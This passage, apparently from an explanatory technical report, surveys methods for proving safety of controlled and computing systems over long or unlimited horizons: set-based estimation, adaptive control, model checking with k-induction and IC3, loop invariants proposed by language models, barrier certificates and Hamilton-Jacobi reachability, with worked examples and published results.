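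Scott, Raimondo and colleagues (2016), in *Constrained zonotopes*, solved this by adding linear equations that the zonotope's coefficients must satisfy. For example, take a square whose coordinates a₁ and a₂ lie between −1 and 1, and a sensor that shows their sum to be between 1 and 2. The remaining states form a triangle in one corner. Zonotopes are symmetric about their centre, so even the smallest one around this triangle has twice its area. A constrained zonotope keeps the square's generators and adds the equation

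a₁ + a₂ = 1.5 + 0.5a₃,

where a₃ also lies between −1 and 1. This describes the triangle exactly. Later predictions change the generators but leave the equation as it is.

Each reading adds coefficients and equations, so the program occasionally has to simplify the set, which enlarges it. Scott and colleagues tested this on 500 random systems. With at most three equations, the sets' radii were on average within 5 per cent of the exact ones, for both two and ten variables. With ten variables, each step took 47 milliseconds. Parallelepipeds took 3 milliseconds, but their radii were about 2.5 times the exact ones. An exact method based on polytopes couldn't get past the fourth step within 20 minutes for most systems with four or more variables.

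### What the sensors cannot see

The running example could include a second variable, z, with z(next) = 1.1z plus a disturbance of up to 0.1. If x and z do not affect each other and the sensor measures only x, the readings keep the interval for x narrow but contain no information about z. If z starts with an uncertainty of 0.3, its interval has a radius of 7.7 after 20 steps and 152 after 50, however accurately the sensor measures x.

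Now suppose that z does affect x, so that x(next) = 1.2x + z + u + w. We can then estimate z from two consecutive readings of x, because z = x(next) − 1.2x − u − w. The two reading errors and the unknown w contribute at most 0.3 + 0.36 + 0.1 = 0.76 to the error in this estimate. By the second reading, z has moved on by one step, so its present value is uncertain by up to 1.1 × 0.76 + 0.1 ≈ 0.94. This bound holds at every reading from the second onwards, although no sensor measures z.

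A system is observable if error-free readings over some period would determine its complete state. Bertsekas and Rhodes prove that the upper limit on the size of their ellipsoid settles at a constant value if the system is observable, its dynamics don't change over time and the disturbances can influence every part of the state. Uncertainty can sometimes stay bounded without observability, because if a variable's dynamics shrink errors over time, its uncertainty levels off even without a sensor.

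### Planning with readings that do not exist yet

A planner cannot know future sensor readings. In the running example, measurements will determine x to within 0.3 at step 20. But if the controller fixes its inputs now, x could by then be anywhere in an interval with a radius of about 30. The later readings would show where x was, but they wouldn't change its path because the inputs would already be fixed.

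A plan gains from later readings only if it includes the controller's response to them. With the correction of −0.7, sensor error and disturbance together add at most 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.31 at each step. The tube therefore has a radius of 0.31/(1 − 0.5) = 0.62 however long the horizon, compared with 0.2 when measurements are exact.

Sensor error also changes which correction is best. A correction of −1.2 gives a narrower tube, with a radius of 0.46, but it can require an input of 0.91, compared with 0.64 for the gentler correction. With exact measurements, the stronger correction gave both the narrower tube and the lower input.

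### Learning the model during operation

The same two-step cycle works for unknown constants in the model, such as a vehicle's mass. Suppose the designers of the running example know only that its growth factor a lies between 1.1 and 1.3, but the controller measures x exactly. After each step,

a = (x(next) − u − w)/x,

so the observation determines a to within 0.1/|x|. At x = 2 that is 0.05, half the original uncertainty. At x = 0.5 it is 0.2, which may rule out nothing, and at x = 0 the controller learns nothing at all. It is safest to keep x near zero, but the controller also learns least there.

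If an observation at x = 2 shows that a lies between 1.15 and 1.25, the uncertainty in the next prediction from that state falls from 0.3 to 0.2. The highest state the controller can hold against the worst case rises from 3.0 to 3.6.

Because a is constant, the set of its possible values never widens between observations. *Robust Adaptive Model Predictive Control* (2019) describes the set with a fixed number of faces and recomputes their positions at each update, so the description doesn't get more complicated. According to *Robust adaptive NMPC using ellipsoidal tubes* (2026), such sets converge to the true value under persistent excitation, meaning the system keeps moving in enough different ways to identify every parameter.

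A proof made before the measurements are taken can guarantee less reduction in uncertainty than they might provide. If the disturbance is zero at every step, all observations at x = 2 leave the same interval of ±0.05. Averaging would narrow a statistical estimate if the errors were independent, but a worst-case bound must hold even if they aren't.

*Planning to Learn* (Srinivasan, Panse and Chou, 2026) reports that most controllers of this kind plan with the current parameter set and use new information only after it arrives. The paper's controller, A-SLS, extends system-level synthesis to plan for what it will learn. For any planned path, it can calculate how large the remaining error could be, though it can't predict the future estimate itself. It treats that error and the future changes in the estimate as disturbances and plans a response to them. The same gust can push a drone off course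 and distort its estimate of the wind, so A-SLS calculates both effects from the same disturbance to avoid combining worst cases that can't happen together.

Srinivasan and colleagues tested A-SLS on a simulated car with two unknown parameters over 70 steps. Learning reduced the volume of the position tube by 82 per cent when the unknown effects acted directly on the quantities the car controls, and by 47 per cent when they did not. All 40 simulated runs in each case stayed inside the tubes.

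In another test, a drone modelled with 12 variables had to learn about the wind, and disturbances were weaker at higher altitudes. When the planner also rewarded informative paths, the drone climbed before heading for its goal. Its position tube shrank to about 3 per cent of its previous volume, or roughly a third of its previous width in each direction.

A-SLS was also fast enough for real-time use on a six-variable drone with an uncertain mass, taking about 5 of the 50 milliseconds available for each plan. Two earlier methods took 188 and 887 milliseconds. Versions that intersected the parameter sets directly finished with smaller parameter sets but had wider position tubes. The size of the final parameter set is therefore a poor indicator of how tight the plans were during the flight.

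The learning model assumes exact measurements of the state variables it learns from. The allowance for linearisation error must also cover the whole original parameter set, so it benefits only indirectly from learning. Like other controllers of this kind, A-SLS needs an initial set that contains the true parameters. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (2026) calls this requirement a critical limitation of existing methods.

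### When no state fits the reading

Sometimes no possible states remain after the correction step. For example, the predicted interval for x may run from 1.54 to 2.46 while the sensor shows 2.9, which would require x to be at least 2.6. At least one assumption must then be false, but the conflict doesn't show which one. The disturbance may have exceeded its limit, the sensor may be faulty, or the model may be wrong. Proofs that relied on these assumptions no longer apply, and may have stopped applying several steps earlier.

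Over-approximation can't cause a false alarm here, because if the larger computed set is empty, so is the true one. But it can hide a fault, because the computed set may still contain states that fit the model after the true set is empty. Scott and colleagues simulated an electric motor whose resistance was 25 per cent higher than in the model. The constrained zonotopes with three equations revealed the fault on average nearly 8 steps before the best earlier zonotope method and 18 steps before parallelepipeds.

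Some model errors can't be detected even with exact sets. Suppose the growth factor in the running example is really 1.3 instead of 1.2, and the real disturbances never exceed 0.05. While x stays within 0.5 of zero, the wrong factor adds at most 0.05 to each step. The total deviation stays within the assumed 0.1, so every reading is consistent with the model, however long the system runs. Yet the model predicts that the controller can hold x at up to 4.5, when the real limit is about 3.2.

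### Verifying the estimator and controller together

A controller that is safe with exact measurements may be unsafe when it acts on estimates. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) therefore treats the controller, sensor and estimator as one system, with the estimation error as an additional unknown input.

In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) also account for how the uncertainty will change as the system moves. They compute a safety filter, a program that overrides the normal controller when the system gets too close to danger. The filter uses the estimated state and its uncertainty rather than the true state. In computing it, they let an imagined opponent choose the unexpected part of each reading, within three standard deviations in the main tests, and enlarge the unsafe region by the current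 uncertainty.

In one test, a simulated car drove past an obstacle using a beacon that measured its position less accurately when it was farther away. The car had to infer its heading from successive positions. The table compares three filters over 2,000 runs each.

| Filter | Runs with a collision | Time steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the estimate as exact | 61.3% | 19% |
| Adds a fixed margin for the largest uncertainty | 0% | 49% |
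| Plans for changing uncertainty | 0% | 29% |

If the estimation errors follow the assumed Gaussian distribution, the car is guaranteed to have at least a 98.9 per cent probability of being outside the unsafe region at any single moment. Paudel and Borquez do not prove a limit for a whole journey. Adding up the remaining 1.1 per cent risk for each moment gives a total of 100 per cent after about 90 moments, so this method guarantees nothing for longer journeys. The filter also relies on a neural network that approximates the safe set. In a harder test, where a pursuer tried to hit the car, 0.1 to 2.5 per cent of runs still ended in a collision.

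## How do hardware and software checkers prove safety for every future step?

A terminal set lets a planner turn a calculation over a few steps into a proof for unlimited time, because the system can stay in the set forever. Tools that check computer chips and programs rely on the same idea and can often find the set automatically. Their models give the exact next state for each state and input, so model error doesn't widen the prediction. The proof is still difficult because it has to cover every step, and a chip may run for trillions of them.

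### Unrolling the system

Bounded model checking, which Armin Biere and colleagues introduced in 1999, searches for a violation within a fixed number of steps k. Let I(s) mean that s is a starting state, Bad(s) that s is a bad state, and T(s, t) that the system can move from s to t in one step. T is the transition relation. The program makes one copy of the state for each moment and joins the copies in a single formula:

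I(s(0)) and T(s(0), s(1)) and … and T(s(k−1), s(k)) and (Bad(s(0)) or … or Bad(s(k))).

A SAT solver then searches for true and false values that satisfy the formula, or proves that none exist. If the system can branch, as hybrid systems can, the formula lists the alternatives, though the solver may need exponential time to search them.

Any solution is a complete run from a starting state to a bad one, so there are no false alarms about the model. If there is no solution, no run reaches a bad state within k steps, but a longer run might. Chip designers often accept this limit and search as deep as they can. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the competition had a separate track for deep searches for several years because the practice is so common in industry.

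For a finite system, checking to some depth is always enough to prove safety for every future step. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) calls this depth the completeness threshold. For a safety property, it is the number of steps the system needs to reach its most distant reachable state by the shortest route. For a 64-bit counter that goes up by one at each clock tick, the threshold is about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps. Even a program that unrolled a billion steps per second would take about 585 years to reach it.

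The threshold is also hard to find. *Structure-Aware Computing, Partial Quantifier Elimination And SAT* (2024) points out that existing methods essentially have to compute every reachable state. With those states, one could check the property directly. A SAT solver can instead look for the longest path that never repeats a state. The length of that path is an upper limit on the threshold, but *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) notes that this limit can be exponentially too large. For example, if an input can set a 20-bit register to any value, the register can reach every state in one step, yet a path can pass through all 1,048,576 states before repeating one.

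### Induction

Checkers can use induction to prove that a property holds at every future step, without setting a horizon. The base case shows that the property holds in every starting state. The induction step shows that every step from a state with the property leads to another state with the property. Neither part requires the solver to consider more than one step.

TU Graz's lecture slides *Verifying Reachability Properties with k-induction* (2026) give an example in which a counter i starts at 0. On each pass, the program resets i to 0 if i equals n and otherwise adds 1. The claim is that i never exceeds n. If n is a billion, unrolling the loop takes a billion steps, while induction takes one, because if i is at most n, the next value is either 0 (when i equals n) or i + 1 (when i is below n), and neither exceeds n.

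However, induction can fail to prove a true property. Consider a system with six states. It starts in state 0 and cycles through states 0, 1 and 2. It also has states 5, 6 and 7, where 5 leads to 6, 6 leads to 7, and 7 leads back to itself. State 7 is bad. No state leads to 5, so the system can never enter this second group, and the property "the state is not 7" always holds.

The induction step fails at state 6, which satisfies the property but leads to state 7, which violates it. The system never enters state 6, but the property doesn't rule it out, so the proof has to cover it.

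k-induction assumes more. Its induction step shows that any k consecutive states with the property lead to another state with the property, and its base case checks the first k states of every run. With k = 2, the step still fails, because 5 and 6 are two good states in a row and 7 follows. With k = 3, it succeeds. Three good states before 7 would have to end in 5 and 6, and no state comes before 5.

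If we add a loop from state 5 to itself, the system can stay in 5 for any number of steps before moving to 6 and 7, so the proof fails for every k. *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) solves this by considering only paths whose states are all different. State 5 can then appear only once, and the proof works again with k = 3.

| Proof | Original system | With a loop at 5 |
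|---|---|---|
| Induction (k = 1) | fails: 6, 7 | fails: 6, 7 |
| k = 2 | fails: 5, 6, 7 | fails: 5, 6, 7 |
| k = 3 | succeeds | fails: 5, 5, 6, 7 |
| k = 3, all states different | succeeds | succeeds |
| Induction on "the state is 0, 1 or 2" | succeeds | succeeds |

*Using Dynamic Analysis to Generate Disjunctive Invariants* (2019) describes a similar failure. A machine holds the values 0, 1 and 2 in the variables x, y and z and rotates them at each step. The claim that x and y always differ is true, but the unreachable state (0, 1, 1) satisfies it and leads to (1, 1, 0), where x and y are equal. If x and y differ in three consecutive states, all three values must be different, so k = 3 is enough to prove the claim.

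If k-induction can prove a property with one value of k, it can also prove it with any larger value, according to *Combining k-Induction with Continuously-Refined Invariants* (2015). But a larger k makes the formulas larger, and requiring all the states on a path to be different means comparing every pair, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for 1,000 steps.

Sheeran and colleagues tested the method on circuits from the chip maker Xilinx, in most cases checking that two independently produced designs always gave the same output. A 64-bit counter took one second with ordinary induction. A 1,000-bit Johnson counter, which cycles through 2,000 states, took 44 seconds with k = 3. But an 11-bit counter that could load a new value at any tick took about 49 minutes, also with ordinary induction. Running time therefore depends on more than the depth of the induction.

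In a finite system, requiring all states on a path to be different guarantees that some k will prove any true safety claim, though that k may be too large to be practical. Programs with unbounded integers have no such guarantee. Suppose x starts at 0 and grows by 3 at each step, and the claim is that x never equals 1,000. For every k, the solver can find a long enough path of different values ending in 994, 997 and 1,000, so k-induction never proves the claim.

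### Finding a stronger claim

In both examples, a stronger claim makes the proof easy. In the six-state system, the claim "the state is 0, 1 or 2" holds at the start, and each of these states leads to another of the three. The claim also rules out state 7, so ordinary induction proves safety with or without the loop. For the growing number, the stronger claim is "x is a multiple of 3".

An invariant about variables that a property doesn't mention can still help prove that property. In a program from *Software Verification with PDR* (2019), a loop can end after any pass. The property is tested only after the loop, so it may be false during many passes without causing a violation. Plain k-induction therefore fails, but it succeeds once another tool supplies the invariant that two variables, y and z, are always equal.

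That tool uses an adaptation of IC3, also known as property-directed reachability, which Aaron Bradley introduced in *SAT-Based Model Checking without Unrolling* (2011). IC3 builds a strong claim from many small lemmas, each of which rules out some states. It keeps a series of sets called frames, F₀, F₁ and so on, and lecture slides from TU Graz (2026) list the conditions they satisfy:

- F₀ contains exactly the starting states.
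- Each frame contains the one before it.
- No frame contains a bad state.
- Every step from a state in one frame leads to a state in the next.

Each frame therefore contains every state the system can reach in that number of steps, and possibly others. If two neighbouring frames are equal, every step from that frame leads back into it, so it is an invariant.

In the six-state example, F₀ contains only state 0, and F₁ starts with all the good states: 0, 1, 2, 5 and 6. State 6 leads to the bad state, 7, so IC3 tries to remove 6 from F₁. It first checks whether any state in F₀ leads to 6. State 0 leads only to 1, so IC3 can add the lemma "the state is not 6".

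IC3 then tries to make the lemma rule out more states. In binary, 6 is 110, and IC3 tests whether it can leave out some of the digits. The shorter lemma "the first digit is not 1" also holds at the start and after one step, and it rules out 5, 6 and 7. F₁ now contains only 0, 1 and 2. The next frame, F₂, also begins with all the good states. The lemma still holds after another step, so IC3 adds it to F₂ as well. F₁ and F₂ are then equal, which completes the proof.

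If a state in the previous frame had led to 6, IC3 would have tried to remove that state first. A chain of such states that goes back to the start is a real violation. Each query covers a single step, so the solver solves a very large number of easy queries instead of a few enormous ones.

### Interpolation

McMillan (2003) showed how to get stronger claims from the proofs that SAT solvers produce during bounded model checking. The method divides the unrolled formula into part A, which contains the starting states and the first step, and part B, which contains the remaining steps and the requirement that one of the later states is bad. If A and B contradict each other, the solver's proof yields an interpolant, which is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only variables that A and B share. Here, those variables describe the state after the first step.

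The interpolant therefore describes a set that contains every state reachable in one step, but none from which the system could reach a bad state within the remaining steps. The method then uses this set as the new starting states, according to slides from the University of Waterloo. If a later interpolant adds no new states, the sets found so far, together with the original starting states, form an invariant.

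With k = 2 in the six-state example, the first interpolant must include 1 and exclude 6 and 7, but it may include 5. If it does, the next round finds a path from 5 through 6 to 7. This path may be a false alarm, because 5 may be unreachable, so the program starts again from state 0 with k = 3. The interpolants must now also exclude 5, since it can reach 7 in the two remaining steps. They can contain only 0, 1 and 2, so they soon stop adding states.

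The frames and interpolants are over-approximations, like the sets in a reachability calculation. But a box or a zonotope includes extra states regardless of where the unsafe states are, whereas IC3 and interpolation construct sets that exclude the unsafe states. A set that is larger than the reachable set can also have a much simpler description.

Beyer, Lee and Wendler, who adapted McMillan's algorithm to software, write in *Interpolation and SAT-Based Model Checking Revisited* (2025) that it is still state of the art for hardware.

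### How well do the checkers work in practice?

Competitions test the checkers on large collections of problems. The table combines hardware results from *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) with software results from *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (Beyer and Strejček, 2026).

| Problems | Number | Time limit | Tool that solved the most | Solved |
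|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits described by individual gates | 330 | 1 hour on 16 cores | rIC3 | 274 (83%) |
| Circuits with memory arrays | 310 | 1 hour on 16 cores | Pono | 165 (53%) |
| C programs that must never reach an error | 14,375 | 15 minutes of processor time | CPAchecker | 8,053 (56%) |

A tool solves a problem by either proving the system safe or finding a violation. rIC3, which is based on IC3, proved 175 circuits safe and found violations in 99. The percentages are hard to compare because the hardware organisers removed every problem that all the tools solved within ten seconds. They still show that tools can often prove safety for unlimited time automatically, but that many problems remain unsolved.

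For circuits described by individual gates, the hardware competition counts a safety proof only if another program can confirm it. The tool has to submit a certificate, which is a second circuit with a stronger property. Froleyks and colleagues define five checks for this certificate. Three establish that the second circuit can match every step of the original and that its property implies the original one. The other two are the base case and step of ordinary induction. None of the checks covers more than one step, even if the original search was very deep. In 2025, the competition did not yet require such certificates for proofs about circuits with memory arrays.

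In the 2024 competition, checking all of rIC3's results added 34 per cent to its total running time. In 2025, 9 of the 992 certificates for safe circuits were invalid. An invalid certificate means that the tool has not proved the circuit safe, although the circuit may still be safe.

Software checkers also make mistakes. UAutomizer, the overall winner for C programs in 2026, declared three faulty programs correct. Beyer and Strejček also report that ESBMC-kind, which uses k-induction, solved 7,273 of the C problems in the table and gave correct answers to another 2,456, but no validator confirmed the evidence for those 2,456 answers.

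### Invariants proposed by language models

Language models can also propose invariants, which a checker can then test. *Loop Invariant Generation* (2025) uses three checks. The invariant must hold when the loop begins, each pass must preserve it, and it must imply the desired property when the loop ends. A wrong guess wastes time but cannot lead to a false proof if the checker is correct.

In that work, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini, combined with a solver that handles arithmetic, found invariants for every problem in Code2Inv, a collection of small loops. These loops are much simpler than many competition programs, so solving all of them is weak evidence that the method would work on large systems. *LLM For Loop Invariant Generation and Fixing* (2025) found that models often need many attempts to produce a correct invariant, and also tested whether they can repair wrong ones.

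A correct invariant may still be useless. For the number that grows by 3, "x is a whole number" is true but doesn't help prove that x never equals 1,000. *Quokka* (2025) therefore measures how much faster a verifier finishes with the model's invariant than without it. *Not All Invariants Are Equal* (2026) trains small models to write invariants that speed up verification. In one example, replacing a long list of cases with a compact range made verification 3.47 times faster, though a single example doesn't show how large the gain usually is.

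### What carries over to physical systems

Induction also works for physical systems. For example, the claim "x is between −0.5 and 0.5" is inductive for the earlier system x(next) = 0.8x + w with |w| at most 0.1, because that interval is an invariant set. The transition relation can include disturbances and model error by allowing several next states. The engineer needs to bound the one-step error at every state in the set, but the errors do not add up over the horizon, because the proof covers only one step.

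That limit is much harder to justify for a car than for a chip. Manufacturers build chips to follow their transition relation, whereas a car's equations only approximate its motion. If w can really reach 0.11, x can move from 0.5 to 0.51, and the claim is no longer inductive. Software falls between the two. Beyer and Strejček complain that C and Java lack a clear formal definition of what each program does, so even an exact calculation may depend on a disputed interpretation of the code.

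The methods for finding invariants also depend on the kind of state. A circuit has finitely many states. A program with whole numbers of unlimited size has infinitely many, but logical formulas can describe them exactly. A car's position and speed vary continuously, so a path can continue forever without repeating a state. Requiring all states on a path to be different therefore no longer guarantees that k-induction will succeed, and finding invariant sets for such systems usually takes other methods.

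A program follows the same rules at its billionth step as at its first, as long as the hardware works, but a car's brakes wear out. A checker can prove that the software always sends a braking command when the measured distance falls below a limit, but whether the car then stops in time depends on the sensors, the road and the brakes. A proof for the car's whole life has to allow for the worst wear, or engineers have to inspect the brakes to confirm that they still meet the proof's assumptions.

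## Which states can be kept safe forever?

A set of states is control invariant if, from each state in the set, some input keeps the system in the set for every allowed disturbance. This is enough for a machine with a controller, which doesn't need a set that is invariant under every input. The largest control invariant set that contains no harmful states consists of exactly the states from which some controller can guarantee safety forever.

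### The largest interval in the running example

The running example is x(next) = 1.2x + u + w, where the input u is between −1 and 1 and the disturbance w is between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose states beyond ±10 are harmful. If the state is at the upper edge c of an interval from −c to c, the strongest correction and the worst disturbance take it to 1.2c − 1 + 0.1. This is still inside the interval if 0.2c ≤ 0.9, so c can be at most 4.5. At 4.5, the full input of −1 exactly offsets the 0.9 added by growth and the 0.1 added by the disturbance. The rule u = −x/4.5 keeps any state that starts between −4.5 and 4.5 within that interval.

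No larger interval can be kept safe forever. If the state starts at 4.5 + e, the worst disturbance moves it to 4.5 + 1.2e even with full input, so its excess over 4.5 grows by 20 per cent per step. A state that starts at 4.6 passes 10 after 22 steps. A safety proof over 20 steps would therefore succeed from 4.6, although no controller can guarantee safety from there for much longer.

A program can find the limit by working backwards from the harmful states. If the state must be at most c at the next step, it can be at most (c + 0.9)/1.2 now. Starting from 10, this gives the highest state from which a controller can guarantee safety over each horizon:

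| Steps | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest safe state | 10 | 9.08 | 6.71 | 5.39 | 4.64 | 4.504 |

A forward prediction with fixed inputs multiplies errors by 1.2 at each step, but this backward calculation divides them by 1.2. If the harmful states began at 20 instead of 10, the result after 40 steps would differ by only 0.007.

The table's values never reach 4.5, so each of these intervals contains states that a controller can't keep safe forever. A program that has to stop early can instead start from a small invariant set and work outwards. If it starts from the interval −0.2 to 0.2, each step backwards adds states that can reach that interval, and after 20 steps the enlarged interval extends to 4.39. The interval is control invariant at every stage, so the proof is valid even if the program stops early.

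### Barrier certificates

With several variables, engineers often describe the set with a function. In 2004, Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, showed how to prove safety with a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
- Wherever B is zero, the motion does not increase B, whatever the disturbance.

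A continuous trajectory can't get from a starting state to an unsafe one without crossing the boundary where B is zero, and the third condition is meant to rule out that crossing. The conditions concern states and don't mention time, so the same check covers every horizon. The program doesn't compute a sequence of sets and has no excess to carry forward. (In a system that moves in discrete steps, the state can jump over the boundary, so the program has to check the whole set.)

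Trajectories of the spiral from the section on contraction, x′ = −x + 10y and y′ = −10x − y, that start inside a circle of radius 1 around the origin stay there, even if a disturbance pushes them in any direction with a speed of up to 0.1. To prove this, let B = x² + y² − 1, which is zero on the circle. The two terms with 10 cancel in the rate of change of B, so the rotation that causes wrapping in upright boxes does not affect the proof. On the circle, the terms with −1 change B at a rate of −2, and the disturbance adds at most 0.2. B therefore falls at a rate of at least 1.8 there, which prevents any trajectory from leaving.

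However, the printed theorem has a gap. Suppose x moves at a constant speed of 1 from a start at −1 towards an unsafe state at 1, and let B = x³. B is negative at the start, positive at the unsafe state and zero only at x = 0. The slope of B is also zero there, so the third condition holds, but the system still reaches the unsafe state. Requiring the gradient of B to be nonzero everywhere on the boundary closes the gap. Ames, Coogan and colleagues note in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) that an earlier theorem on control barrier functions omitted the same requirement, although its proof relied on it.

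Prajna and Jadbabaie give a stricter version, in which the motion must not increase B at any state, even far from the boundary. This version avoids the gap and makes the search convex, so a computer can look for a polynomial B directly with sums of squares, which engineers also use to find contraction metrics. For the original conditions, Prajna and Jadbabaie use an iterative search that starts from a solution to the stricter ones.

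The stricter version can rule out simple proofs. In the spiral, the disturbance is stronger than the inward motion close to the centre, so B = x² + y² − 1 can rise there. No polynomial satisfies the stricter version for this system. Very close to the centre, the disturbance can move the state in any direction, so B would have to be constant in that region, and a polynomial that is constant in a region is constant everywhere.

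Systems with several modes need one function per mode, and a switch must not take the system from a value of zero or below to a positive one. The proof therefore doesn't branch when the number of possible switching sequences grows. For the bouncing ball, with height h and velocity v, the energy gives a certificate:

B = 9.81h + v²/2 − 9.81 × 1.1.

A ball dropped from at most 1.1 metres starts with B at or below zero. B stays constant during flight and decreases at each bounce, so the ball never rises above 1.1 metres, however many times it bounces. This proof takes a few lines, whereas a reachability program has to compute every bounce. But unlike a reachable set, the proof doesn't show when the ball bounces.

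*A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* extends the method to random disturbances, where it gives an upper limit on the probability of reaching the unsafe set.

### Control barrier functions

A barrier certificate applies to a system whose controller is already fixed. A control barrier function helps to choose the input. By convention its sign is reversed, so a function h is zero or positive on the safe set and negative outside it. Ames and colleagues require that at every state some input achieves

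ḣ ≥ −α(h),

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary h is zero, so it must not fall. Further inside, h may fall, but the permitted rate decreases as the system approaches the boundary.

The continuous system x′ = 0.2x + u + w, with the same limits on u and w as the running example, also has 4.5 as its largest safe state. With h = 4.5 − x and α(h) = 0.5h for the upper limit, the condition under the worst disturbance is u ≤ 2.15 − 0.7x. A safety filter applies the allowed input closest to the normal controller's choice. If the normal controller always chooses +0.5, the filter leaves this unchanged at x = 2, reduces it to 0.05 at x = 3, and replaces it with −0.65 at x = 4 and −1 at x = 4.5. With α(h) = 5h, the filter wouldn't intervene at x = 4 and would have to correct much more abruptly near 4.5.

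The condition on the boundary goes back to Mitio Nagumo in the 1940s, and Ames and colleagues describe how others rediscovered it several times. They also state a converse. If the safe set is closed and bounded, h has a nonzero gradient on the set's boundary, and some controller can keep the system in the set, then h is a control barrier function on the set.

If noise or model error pushes the system slightly outside the set, a controller that also satisfies the condition there will bring it back. This requires some spare input, and the largest safe set leaves none at its edge. In the example, no input can guarantee a return from above 4.5. With the smaller set from −4 to 4, the controller can still recover from states between 4 and 4.5. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) studies more generally how perturbing the model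 affects the guarantee.

### A game against the disturbance

Barrier methods require the designer to guess the form of a suitable function. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes such a function by treating safety as a game between the controller, which steers the system away from the unsafe states, and the disturbance, which pushes it toward them.

Let l(x) be the signed distance from x to the unsafe set, which is negative inside the set. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l that occurs between time t and the end of the horizon T if the system starts from x at time t and both players play optimally. If V is positive, the controller can keep the system safe until T. The states where V is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube.

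Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain that the disturbance has a slight advantage because it can respond to the controller's input at every instant. The guarantee has to cover the worst possible disturbance for whatever the controller does, even though a real disturbance such as wind doesn't react to the controller.

V satisfies the equation

min{∂V/∂t + H, l(x) − V} = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x),

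where H is the largest value over u of the smallest value over d of ∇V·f(x, u, d). Here f is the rule for the system's motion, d is the disturbance and ∇V is the gradient of V, so ∇V·f is the rate at which the motion changes V. The controller chooses u to make this rate as large as possible, and the disturbance makes it as small as possible. The second part of the equation ensures that V never exceeds the present distance. A program sets V equal to l at time T and works backwards in small steps. The gradient also gives the controller the best input at each state.

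A longer horizon can only lower V, because it gives the disturbance more time. The safe set therefore shrinks as the horizon grows, and its limit is the largest set that a controller can keep safe forever. The running example's table showed the same process in discrete steps, with a limit of 4.5.

The theorem that connects V to safety also needed a correction. In *An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues (2026) found that the standard version, published by Ian Mitchell, Alexandre Bayen and Claire Tomlin in 2005, lacks a convexity condition on the disturbance. In their counterexample, an object moves forward at constant speed towards a single forbidden point. The controller can push it sideways at any speed from −1 to 1, while the disturbance can push only at exactly −1 or 1. V is zero when the object is in line with the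 point, so by the standard theorem the disturbance can force a collision. But if the controller waits, the disturbance has to push the object to one side. The controller can then push the same way at full speed, and the disturbance can at best cancel that push, so the object misses the point.

In this case, the old theorem classifies a safe state as unsafe, which does no harm. A related error in the literature, about systems that must reach a target, is more serious because it can imply that the controller will succeed when the disturbance can prevent it. Both errors affect only states where V is exactly zero, and Hirsch and colleagues don't consider them an immediate concern for practitioners.

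### What a grid costs

Programs usually store V on a grid. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million cells and six need 10¹². At four bytes per cell, the six-variable grid takes four terabytes. A quadrotor model with 12 variables would need 10²⁴ cells. A polynomial barrier certificate of degree 4 in 12 variables has only 1,820 coefficients, but a certificate of that form may not exist.

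Faster hardware has helped with small systems. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver that runs on a single graphics processor. With 51 points per variable, it computes the tube for a three-variable pursuit between two vehicles in 9 milliseconds. A four-variable pursuit takes 222 milliseconds at the same resolution, which is too slow to repeat 30 times per second. The grid that is fast enough has only 31 points per variable. With four variables, doubling the number of points per variable makes the computation take about 32 times as long, because there are 16 times as many cells and the time steps have to be half as long. Weekly and Bayen recommend other methods for systems with more than four variables.

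### Does a grid avoid compounding errors?

In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Albert Lin, Alessandro Pinto and Somil Bansal compared their grid-based tool, RoVer-CoRe, with NNV 2.0, a tool that moves sets. They used a simulated rover that drives at 1 metre per second past a round obstacle with a radius of 1 metre. The rover's state consists of two position coordinates and a heading. A neural network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons steers it using estimates of this state, which can be wrong by up to 0.5 metres in each position coordinate and 0.1 radians in heading.

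Both tools computed the states from which the rover might hit the obstacle. RoVer-CoRe used a grid with 100 points per variable. NNV divided the obstacle set into 100 slices by heading, then ran the motion backwards in time and enclosed the result in a box after each step. The table gives the volumes in square metres times radians. The obstacle itself accounts for about 19.7 of these units at every horizon, so the last column leaves it out.

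| Horizon | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Ratio | Ratio without the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 | 3.7 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

NNV's sets were 1.9 to 3.2 times as large as the grid method's. Lin and colleagues attribute the rising ratio to the wrapping effect and conclude that the grid method avoids this compounding error entirely. The grid method's sets are clearly tighter, but the table is weak evidence that the error compounds. Without the obstacle, the ratio starts at 4.1 and doesn't rise after that. When they ran NNV without the box at each step, the ratio at one second fell only from 2.4 to 2.0, so the boxes explain about a quarter of the excess at that horizon. Much of the rest may come from looser bounds on the neural network.

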